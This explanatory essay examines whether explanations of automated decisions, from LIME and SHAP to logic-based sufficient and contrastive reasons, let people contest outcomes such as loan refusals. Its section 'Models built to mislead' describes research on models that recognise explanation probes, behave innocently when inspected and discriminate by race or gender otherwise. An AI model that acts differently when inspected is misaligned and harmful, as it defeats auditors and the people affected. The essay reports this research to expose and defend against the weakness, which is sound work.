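# Explanations with formal guarantees and the legal right to contest automated decisions

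## What contesting an automated decision requires, and what a guarantee could add

An automated decision is one about a person that a computer model makes, or that an organisation makes largely on the basis of a model's output. Lenders use such models to accept or refuse applicants, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Contesting a decision means challenging it afterwards and asking for it to be corrected or withdrawn. Laws in the European Union and the United States give some of the people affected a right to an explanation, partly so that they can contest the decision. Most explanations that organisations supply today come from a separate calculation run after the decision, with no proof that it describes the model correctly. Computer scientists have also developed explanations that come with a proof, but the proofs establish different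 things, and a person who has been refused may need something that none of them covers.

### The questions an applicant may press

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. Its letter states that a computer assessed the application, and it sets out the rule that she failed. She may want to press any of these questions:

- Were my data right?
- Was the stated rule the one applied?
- Is the rule lawful and reasonable?

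The data behind an automated decision can contain mundane mistakes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have made a clerical error, or its records may be out of date. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that the applicant may have changed jobs, her credit history may contain duplicate entries, or the lender may have picked up the public records of someone with the same name. An applicant will often not notice such mistakes, because she typically knows only the values she entered herself. Huang and Grote propose that the bank show Aisha the record it holds and ask her to confirm it, since an explanation of the decision might not expose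 the mistake.

It is harder for an outsider to find out whether the bank applied the stated rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) observes that however much an authority discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from such a dispute. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear indications that this information was false. It also worried that if nobody could check such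 information, any company could falsify it, and the right to receive it would be useless.

A bank can also apply its stated rule exactly, to correct data, and still treat the applicant wrongly. Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. A lawsuit alleged that the tests had no bearing on how well he would do the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions, including his bipolar disorder. That complaint was against the rule itself, so a perfect record of his answers and a perfect account of the scoring would not have addressed it.

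### The laws that call for an explanation

Two regulations matter most in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, owes this explanation, rather than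 the provider that supplies it. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explain Yourself* that only the deployer has the context to understand what part the system played.

A lender in the United States that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse-action notice, which states the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the federal rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the lender thought the period too short.

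Due process is the US Constitution's guarantee that government will follow fair procedures, usually notice and some opportunity to be heard, before it deprives a person of liberty or property. Because it binds public bodies, it can help someone whose benefits a state agency stops based on a computer's output, but an applicant refused by a private bank must rely on credit law. Kroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, who in 2008 described systemic errors in automated eligibility decisions for federal benefits and likened automated decision-making to adjudication in secret.

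### Models, features and explanations

A model here is a procedure that takes in information about a person and returns an output, such as "accept", "refuse" or a score. Each item of information is a feature, such as income or the number of late payments. A programmer may write the model by hand as a short list of rules, or a machine-learning program may derive it from records of past applicants. A machine-learned model can involve so many numbers that nobody can work out its rule by reading it.

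*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, and a false explanation satisfies it. The paper treats truth as a separate requirement, called explanation accuracy. Researchers more often call this faithfulness, meaning that an explanation's account of a model matches how the model behaves.

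Explanations today usually take the form of attributions, numbers that express how much each feature contributed to the output. The main methods for computing them are SHAP and LIME. For a loan decision, for example, LIME runs the model on many artificial applicants who resemble the real one, then fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the attributions, and the sum approximates the model for applicants similar to the real one. Someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is therefore disputing an approximation of the model, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) puts it. The lender can concede that the explanation is wrong without conceding anything about the decision.

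A guaranteed explanation comes with a precise claim that somebody has proved, or that someone other than the explainer can check. The wording of the claim matters because the guarantee covers only what the claim states.

### The loan example

The following lending rule is a fictitious example. It has four features, each either true (1) or false (0).

| Feature | Meaning | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
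| H | Credit history under two years | 1 |
| U | Card use above 80% of the limit | 1 |
| D | Late payment in the past year | 1 |
| L | Loan above 10,000 euros | 0 |

The model refuses loan applicants who have both a short credit history (H) and heavy card use (U), or both a recent late payment (D) and a large loan (L). It accepts everyone else.

The model refuses the applicant because she has a short history and heavy card use. Her late payment does not affect this decision, since it would count only if she had asked for more than 10,000 euros. If her card use fell to 80% of the limit or below and nothing else changed, the model would accept her.

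Four yes-or-no features give sixteen combinations, and the rule refuses seven of them. Anyone can therefore check a statement about this model by going through every case. This is not possible for a model with hundreds of features, many of them numerical, so proofs about real models take more work.

The example also shows which data errors matter. Suppose the bank has recorded the late payment by mistake. The applicant can ask the bank to correct the record, but the model will still refuse her. (The correction could help her later, if she applies for a larger loan.) If the bank has instead overstated her card use and the true figure is 60%, correcting that entry reverses the decision. More generally, Freiesleben and colleagues state that if the model itself is sound, an applicant has good grounds to contest when she can prove that her true feature values differ from the recorded ones and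 that the model decides differently on the true values. They argue that she should be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to find out whether the decision would change.

### What a guarantee might cover

A guarantee might establish that the explanation is faithful, that a particular model made the decision, or that the decision was correct, but proving one of these does not prove the others.

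In the loan example, the bank might tell the applicant that a short history together with heavy card use leads to refusal whatever the other features are. This explanation is faithful because it is true of the model, and she can confirm it by checking the four possible combinations of D and L. If the bank said instead that the late payment caused the refusal, the explanation would be unfaithful, even though the late payment is real and appears in the rule. Phillips and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct; a bad decision can have a perfectly faithful explanation.

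A proof is always about a particular model, so whether that model made the decision must be established separately. Suppose the bank publishes the rule above but runs a harsher one, which refuses if (H and U) or D. Both rules refuse the applicant, so she can't detect the switch from the outcome. The bank then gives her an explanation, with a valid proof, that reducing her card use would secure the loan. This is true of the published rule, but when she pays down her card and applies again, the bank refuses her because of the late payment. Analysing the published rule could not have revealed the problem. She needed evidence that this rule had been applied to her case. The bank could, for instance, provide a commitment, which is a published cryptographic value that binds it to one model without revealing that model, together with proof that the committed model produced her refusal.

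Kroll and colleagues call the broader property procedural regularity, which means that an authority decides cases under announced rules and applies those rules consistently. They add that procedural regularity does not make the rules good policy.

That leaves the correctness of the decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues define in two ways. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. For a bank that wants to lend to people who repay, a decision is normatively correct if the bank lends when y = 1 and refuses when y = 0. But nobody can observe y at the time of the decision, so the bank has to work with probabilities. Let x be the applicant's true features, p(x) the actual probability that a person with those features repays, and τ the lowest probability that the bank will tolerate. The decision is epistemically correct if the bank lends exactly when p(x) is greater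 than τ.

The bank does not know p either. It decides by comparing τ with a model's estimate of p, calculated from recorded features that may differ from x. Both the estimate and the record can therefore be wrong, and a proof about how the model treats the recorded features does not reveal either error. In the loan example, one can prove that the rule refuses anyone with H = 1 and U = 1. The proof does not show whether such people default often enough to justify refusing them, or whether this applicant's card use was really above 80%.

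Under these definitions, the bank also has to meet only its own aims and tolerance for risk, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge. A decision can be correct in both of their senses and still be unlawful. The legal standard can also change while the model stays the same. In April, the CFPB (2026) amended the US credit rules on whether the statute covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on a protected group.

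To establish whether the stated rule was the one applied, the applicant needs guarantees of both faithfulness and identity. Current cryptographic and logical tools are aimed at this question and can add the most here. They help only indirectly with whether her data were right. With a faithful explanation, she knows to check the entries for credit history and card use rather than dispute a late payment that did not affect the outcome, but she still needs to see her record and have evidence of the true figures.

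Whether a rule is lawful and whether it is reasonable are separate questions. Some legal requirements can be translated into a precise property of a model, and an authority can prove that its system has that property. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a credit system that must not use race. Such a proof does not rule out the use of a proxy, such as a postcode that tracks race closely. Reasonableness has no formal definition, so it cannot be proved in this way. A guarantee can still establish what the rule is, so that the parties can focus on arguing about its merits.

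Huang and Grote distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and they adopt the less demanding standard in their own account of contesting. By that standard, a proof that the bank would have accepted the applicant had she been a man, with every other feature unchanged, should be enough to make the bank review its refusal. Overturning the refusal would depend on the law that applies and on the bank's answer.

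## Feature attributions computed after the decision

LIME and SHAP both compute attributions by running the model on altered versions of a person's record, so neither needs access to the model's internals. They alter the record and summarize the results differently, so their attributions mean different things.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain what a model f decided about a person x, the method goes through four steps:

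1. Generate artificial records, often thousands of them, by randomly altering x.
2. Run the model on each artificial record z and note the output f(z).
3. Give each record a weight that shrinks with its distance from x: πₓ(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²).
4. Find the weighted sum of features, g, that best reproduces the outputs, with errors on nearby records counting most.

In the fourth step, the software chooses g to minimise

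Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the artificial records, z′ is a simplified version of z that a person can read, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on how many features g may use. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

The kernel width σ controls how much weight the method gives to records far from the applicant, and its value can completely change the explanation. The loan example has only sixteen possible records, so the coefficients below use all of them instead of a random sample. The squared distance between two records is the number of features that differ.

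| Kernel width σ | H (short history) | U (heavy card use) | D (late payment) | L (large loan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Very large | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With a very small width, the coefficients describe the effect of changing one feature alone. Her history and card use then matter, and her late payment does not. With a very large width, the late payment counts as much as the short history, because the sum approximates the rule for all sixteen kinds of applicant. Both rows are calculated correctly, and a bank could report either one and truthfully say that it had used LIME.

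### How SHAP works

SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary. With n features in a set F, the attribution of feature i is

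φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. There is a simpler way to read this. Reveal the applicant's features one at a time in a random order, and record how much the average output moves when feature i appears. The attribution is the mean of that movement over all possible orders.

In the loan example, let v(S) be the chance of refusal when the features in S have the applicant's values and each of the others is set by an independent fair coin flip. When S is empty, the chance is 7/16, because the rule refuses seven of the sixteen combinations. When S contains all four features, it is 1. SHAP divides the difference, 9/16, among the features.

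| Feature | Her value | Attribution | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (short history) | 1 | 61/192 | 0.32 |
| U (heavy card use) | 1 | 61/192 | 0.32 |
| D (late payment) | 1 | 13/192 | 0.07 |
| L (large loan) | 0 | −27/192 | −0.14 |

The late payment has a positive score. Some lenders take their reasons for refusal from these scores. If the bank does this and lists the three largest, it will name the late payment, even though removing the late payment alone would not change the refusal.

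The four features can appear in 24 orders. In six of them, D comes first and raises the chance of refusal from 7/16 to 10/16. In another four, it comes second, after H or U, and raises the chance from 5/8 to 3/4. In the remaining fourteen it has no effect, either because H and U already determine the outcome or because L is already known and the loan is small. The average over all 24 is 13/192. The score therefore reflects the effect of a late payment when the loan size is unknown, although the bank knows that her loan is small.

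Three papers generalise this complaint. They call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the decision. For this applicant, the only such rule is that a short history with heavy card use leads to refusal, so D and L are irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) analyses a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. A defender of SHAP can fairly answer that it was designed to measure average contribution, which is different from relevance in this sense. But someone who reads "late payment"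 in a list of reasons will probably think the late payment mattered in her case.

The scores also depend on the choice to fill in unrevealed features with coin flips. A real lender fills them in from a reference population, such as its past applicants. Suppose this bank compares her only with people who asked for 10,000 euros or less. The late payment can't affect the decision for anyone in that group, so D and L both score zero, and H and U score 3/8 each. The late payment has disappeared from the list, although the bank has changed neither the rule nor her record.

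The same thing happens with actual credit records. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares declined applicants with applicants who passed, and finds that the leading factor depends on which passing applicants are chosen. Use of revolving credit becomes the largest contribution when the passing applicants' histories of missed payments are more similar to those of the declined applicants.

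An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of features. Four features have 16 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools. Twenty-one said they had often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction from different methods. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

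The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants in Florida using seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has twenty features. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images.

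Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they dealt with such conflicts at work. Only 14 described encountering the problem, so the percentages in the paper are based on few people. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve it. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a credit-risk model with seventeen features. The two methods share eight of their ten highest-ranked features but put them in different orders. LIME's top feature, owning one's home outright, ranks eleventh under SHAP. If a notice listed only a few reasons, those reasons would therefore depend on which method the lender used.

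LIME with a narrow kernel measures sensitivity near the applicant, while SHAP measures departure from an average, so the two can differ widely, as in the loan example, even when both are calculated correctly. "The main reasons for the decision" is therefore not a well-defined quantity until someone says how to measure it.

Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the decisions stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the correlation between the two models' SHAP feature rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, often disagreed. Thackshanaramana treats this as a lottery for the person affected, whose explanation depends on which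 type of model was used.

That conclusion needs some care, because two models can reach the same decisions by different routes, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. The published rule and the harsher secret rule described earlier both refuse the loan applicant, but a late payment alone is enough for refusal only under the secret rule. The greater worry is about incentives, since a bank with several equally accurate models can choose the one with the most convenient explanations.

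*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete (ranking every feature). The proof was checked by computer in the Lean language. Someone contesting a decision can give up stability, because she only needs a ranking that is faithful to the model used in her case. An auditor who wants a single ranking that will still hold after the model is retrained needs stability, and so must give up faithfulness or completeness.

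### What can be inferred from an attribution

An applicant who receives a list of attributions will want to draw conclusions from it, such as that raising her income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many models SHAP does not support such conclusions.

An applicant can't tell from a SHAP attribution whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her risk score, even if the lender's model uses no other feature. SHAP attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so with one feature, income is assigned the whole difference. If her score is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income is assigned 0.2. In a model where the score rises with income in some ranges and falls in others, a slightly higher income could move her score in either direction, and the attribution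 would be 0.2 in both cases.

The theorem extends this to many features. A user must decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and she may look only at the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which she gets the answer right under each hypothesis, taken over the worst model that fits it. For any method whose attributions add up in this way, and which handles features separately whenever the model does,

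specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin does equally well. The proof constructs a model for any combination of attribution and local behaviour.

The theorem applies only when the features take a range of values and the class of possible models is rich enough for outputs to vary freely on inputs that differ from the applicant's, as they can in neural networks. It therefore does not cover the loan example, which has four yes-or-no features. It also does not cover LIME. Because the worst case it describes may be rare, the researchers also ran experiments on five ordinary datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP came close to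 random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on the non-image data, but in many cases it was no better than guessing, and a user could not tell in advance which would be true.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the blunter approach of running the model repeatedly on altered inputs and observing the outputs. They calculate that, for a model with ten features and an output that cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes a modest amount of computation, but an applicant without access to the model cannot do it.

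In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) ask what an explanation adds to the bare decision. From the decision alone, a refused loan applicant can list every model that would have refused her, given what she knows about the kind of model the bank uses. They define an explanation as informative if it shortens this list enough to rule out some patterns of decisions about other people. They prove that SHAP values, even exact ones, are uninformative if the model may be a decision tree of any size. The values become informative if the applicant knows that the tree is shallow, meaning that it reaches each decision after only a few tests. This result suggests that a bank could make attributions more useful by also guaranteeing that its model is simple, although it could show the applicant a simple enough model directly.

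### Models built to mislead

The results so far assume that whoever provides the explanation is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a provider who wants to discriminate and still pass inspection. Both methods query the model on artificial records, which often look unlike real people because the software alters features without regard to how they normally go together. A model that can distinguish artificial records from real ones can discriminate against real applicants and give unbiased outputs when an explanation method is testing it.

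The researchers built such models for three datasets. Each model decided on race alone or, for the German loan applicants, on gender alone, but switched to a harmless decoy feature when a record looked artificial. LIME ranked the decoy first instead of race for every COMPAS defendant tested, and instead of gender for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack was less effective against SHAP, displacing race from first place for 84% of the defendants and gender for 85% of the loan applicants. The models designed to fool SHAP also no longer reproduced all the original discriminatory decisions, matching them for 91% of defendants and 80% of loan applicants.

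*Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the attack in ten experiments on credit scoring and criminal justice and still finds the weakness. With one exception, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first no more than 5% of the time. The paper proposes another explanation method that withstands this particular attack.

An inspector who reads the source code might well find a component that detects artificial records. Such deliberate deception is therefore risky for a company, and it may be unnecessary.

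### Cooperative and adversarial uses

Attributions became popular for good reasons. They are cheap: Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. They work on any model, and the company does not have to disclose it. SHAP also has an axiomatic basis. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express an output as a baseline plus one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once:

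- The numbers add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall.

These properties are proved, so an exact SHAP value carries a kind of guarantee. But it covers only how the values divide up a total, so the applicant cannot learn from it which facts forced the refusal or what would reverse it.

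Developers can also test attributions. For example, they can measure how well LIME's weighted sum reproduces the model on the artificial records and report the result with the explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) describes other measures, such as infidelity, which is meant to capture how far an attribution departs from the model's behaviour, and sensitivity, which captures how robust the attribution is. Most methods give correct attributions for a model that is itself a weighted sum of features.

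Even an approximate explanation can be valuable to someone who wants to know the truth. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. A developer who sees this can fix the data without knowing whether the attribution was 0.3 or 0.4.

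Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, accept such uses but object to relying on attributions where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests, as when a bank has refused a loan and the customer may want to challenge the decision. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference population. Each choice can alter the result, and most have several defensible options. The bank can therefore try several reasonable explanations and send the one that is hardest to dispute, without falsifying anything. In one of the paper's examples, changing the reference population from one group to the whole dataset moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.

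One remedy would be to make companies declare their choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a reporting checklist and organises the methods by assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which baseline contributions are measured against. Disclosure would stop a bank from switching methods between applicants unnoticed. Bordt and colleagues doubt that it would achieve much more, because a complicated model has no single correct attribution for an inspector to compare with the bank's. The inspector could check that the bank had run the software properly, but would have no grounds for insisting on a different reference population.

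They add that even a basic check of whether an explanation fits the model requires permission to run the model on chosen inputs. They argue that an inspector with that permission should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by looking for discrimination with data she selects. This may go too far in general, since an attribution can still suggest where to look first. But it is right about the loan applicant's late payment, because one run of the model with D changed to 0 would show that the refusal stands, which the SHAP score of 13/192 does not.

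## Explanations proved by logic: sufficient and contrastive reasons

Running the model once with D changed to 0 shows what would happen if only the late payment disappeared. Other features might differ too, and a model with many features has too many combinations to run one by one. Researchers therefore translate the model into a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that either finds a combination that makes a claim about the model false or proves that none exists.

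### What the two kinds of reason guarantee

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that forces the decision whatever the other features are. Let f be the model, x her record and S a set of features. S is sufficient if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every record z

and it is a sufficient reason if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee. Many papers, including *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), use the name "abductive explanation" for the same thing.

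A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change could reverse the decision while everything else stays the same:

f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one record z

Again, S must contain no redundant features. "Smallest" has only this meaning in both definitions, so another reason for the same decision may have fewer features.

In the loan example, the only sufficient reason for the refusal is {H, U}, a short history with heavy card use. The contrastive reasons are {H} and {U}, since changing either one would lead to acceptance. SHAP gave the late payment (D) and the loan size (L) non-zero scores, although neither feature appears in any sufficient or contrastive reason.

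Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, argue for such explanations with an invented example. A bank tells Clive that it refused him a loan because of his age range and income range, but it has just approved his friend Bessie's loan for exactly the same reasons. The paper cites experiments in which explanations from methods that only sample the model fitted people with opposite outcomes up to 99.7% of the time, for some datasets and models. A sufficient reason cannot fit people with opposite outcomes. If a short history and heavy card use guarantee a refusal, the model cannot have accepted anyone who has both.

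The guarantee covers only the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that people who share a sufficient reason get the same outcome, but the model's confidence in that outcome may vary. The paper extends the method to cover confidence as well, which matters if a lender uses the confidence score to set an interest rate.

### How the two kinds of reason are related

Suppose a second applicant has the same short history, heavy card use and late payment, but asks for 15,000 euros. All four of her features are 1, so she fails both parts of the rule. Her rejection has two sufficient reasons, {H, U} and {D, L}. To be accepted, she would need to change one feature in each, so the contrastive reasons are {H, D}, {H, L}, {U, D} and {U, L}.

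Each of her contrastive reasons contains a feature from each sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this pattern holds in general, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive reasons, and vice versa.

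Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If some pair shared none, one could reverse the decision by changing the features in the contrastive reason while every feature in the sufficient reason kept its value. This is a contradiction, because those values guarantee the decision.

It follows that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive reason (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). To find out whether gender contributed to a refusal in this sense, one can therefore examine whichever kind of reason is easier to compute.

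### The deletion algorithm

A simple procedure finds one sufficient reason:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Use a solver to search for a record that matches the applicant on all the features still fixed but gets a different decision.
4. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again and keep it. If the solver proves that there is none, leave the feature free.
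5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature, and return the features that are still fixed.

For the first loan applicant, four queries are enough.

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (short history) | U, D, L | Yes, if H = 0 | Keep H |
| U (heavy card use) | H, D, L | Yes, if U = 0 | Keep U |
| D (late payment) | H, U, L | No | Leave D free |
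| L (large loan) | H, U | No | Leave L free |

The procedure needs to test each feature only once. If freeing H can change the decision, freeing H together with other features can too, because the solver has more records to choose from.

The solver needs the model written as constraints. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show this with a tiny neural network that has two yes-or-no inputs. It outputs 1 if max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is greater than zero and 0 otherwise, so the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. They write the network as a few equations, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is negative. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the output is 1. If x₁ is freed, the solver can set it to 0, which makes the sum −0.5 and the output 0, so x₁ stays in the reason. If x₁ is fixed at 1 and x₂ is freed, the sum is either 0.5 or 1.5. Both are positive, so x₂ is unnecessary and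 the reason is {x₁}.

The constraints must describe the model the lender actually uses. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers compute reasons on a simpler substitute for a complicated model, and that the guarantee may then not hold for the original.

### Which models are easy

The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features, so the cost depends mainly on how hard each query is.

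A decision tree leads each applicant through a series of tests to an outcome. To find out whether some fixed values force a refusal, a program can check whether any branch that ends in acceptance is compatible with those values. Monotone models, in which raising a feature can push the decision in only one direction, are also easy to check. The program only needs to give every free feature its most favourable value and run the model once. The loan rule is monotone because each of its features can only count against the applicant.

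Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest features is harder. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) review the known results in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. The problem is NP-hard for decision trees, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and it is harder still for neural networks. Finding the contrastive reason with the fewest features is quick for trees but NP-hard for neural networks. Searching for the smallest reason may not be worthwhile in practice, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that experiments found little reduction in length.

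*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all the contrastive reasons for a decision tree's decision in polynomial time, which means the time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the tree. A bank that uses a single tree could therefore determine with certainty whether gender is part of any reason for a refusal.

Lenders often combine hundreds of decision trees in one model. Finding sufficient reasons for such models is hard in theory, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe experiments in which solvers explained large random forests, which are models of this kind, faster than Anchors, a popular method that looks for nearly sufficient sets by sampling, without any proof. In 2022, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still counted neural networks among the models with no efficient solution.

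### Neural networks

A typical unit in a neural network outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on if it is positive. A solver may have to consider both cases for every unit, and a hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Solvers can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the number of units.

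Most work on larger networks therefore proves a weaker guarantee, in which a free feature may move only a small distance ε from its actual value instead of taking any value. This is a natural guarantee for images, because a slight change in brightness should not change the classification of a digit from 7 to 1. For a loan, a proof that the refusal stands if the applicant's income moves by 1% does not show that it would stand if her income doubled.

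Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the queries by abstraction and refinement. Their program merges units that behave alike into a much smaller network, whose output is a range guaranteed to contain the original output. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the small network, it is sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program looks for an input that changes the original network's decision. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10 percentage points each time.

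They set ε to 0.01 and tested a handwritten-digit recognition network with seven hidden layers of 200 units each. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds. For a traffic-sign recognition network, it fell from about six and a half hours to just under three. When they stopped the computation after 100 seconds, the digit explanations averaged 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the deletion algorithm run on the full network. Anchors took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient even in this weaker sense.

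In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) handled larger networks by reusing work from one query in the next and searching for changed decisions close to where the previous search ended. The table gives their averages for handwritten digits.

| Units (approximate) | ε | Time per image | Pixels in the explanation (of 784) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 |
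| 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 255 |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457 |

The last row averages only three images. For that network, computing a reason under the standard definition took almost four hours per image, and the solver never found a pixel change that altered the decision. It ran out of time on 452 pixels, which the algorithm kept as a precaution. The revised definition that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose separates features that have been shown to matter from those that the solver could not settle. Of the 457 pixels in its explanations, about 207 came with a change that altered the decision, and 249 remained unresolved. An applicant would need the same separation, since otherwise a feature might be listed as a reason for her refusal only because a solver had timed out.

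FAME, the method developed by Boumazouza and colleagues, saves time by freeing many features at once. This is risky if a program tests the features only one by one. For the second loan applicant, the refusal stands if either H or D is freed alone, but freeing both allows an acceptance. FAME avoids this mistake by calculating a limit on the features' combined effect. On one traffic-sign network, it returned an average of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while the leading earlier method took 185 seconds to return 338. The researchers also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. FAME's explanations are always sufficient within ε, but they may include features that a slower, more exact solver would remove.

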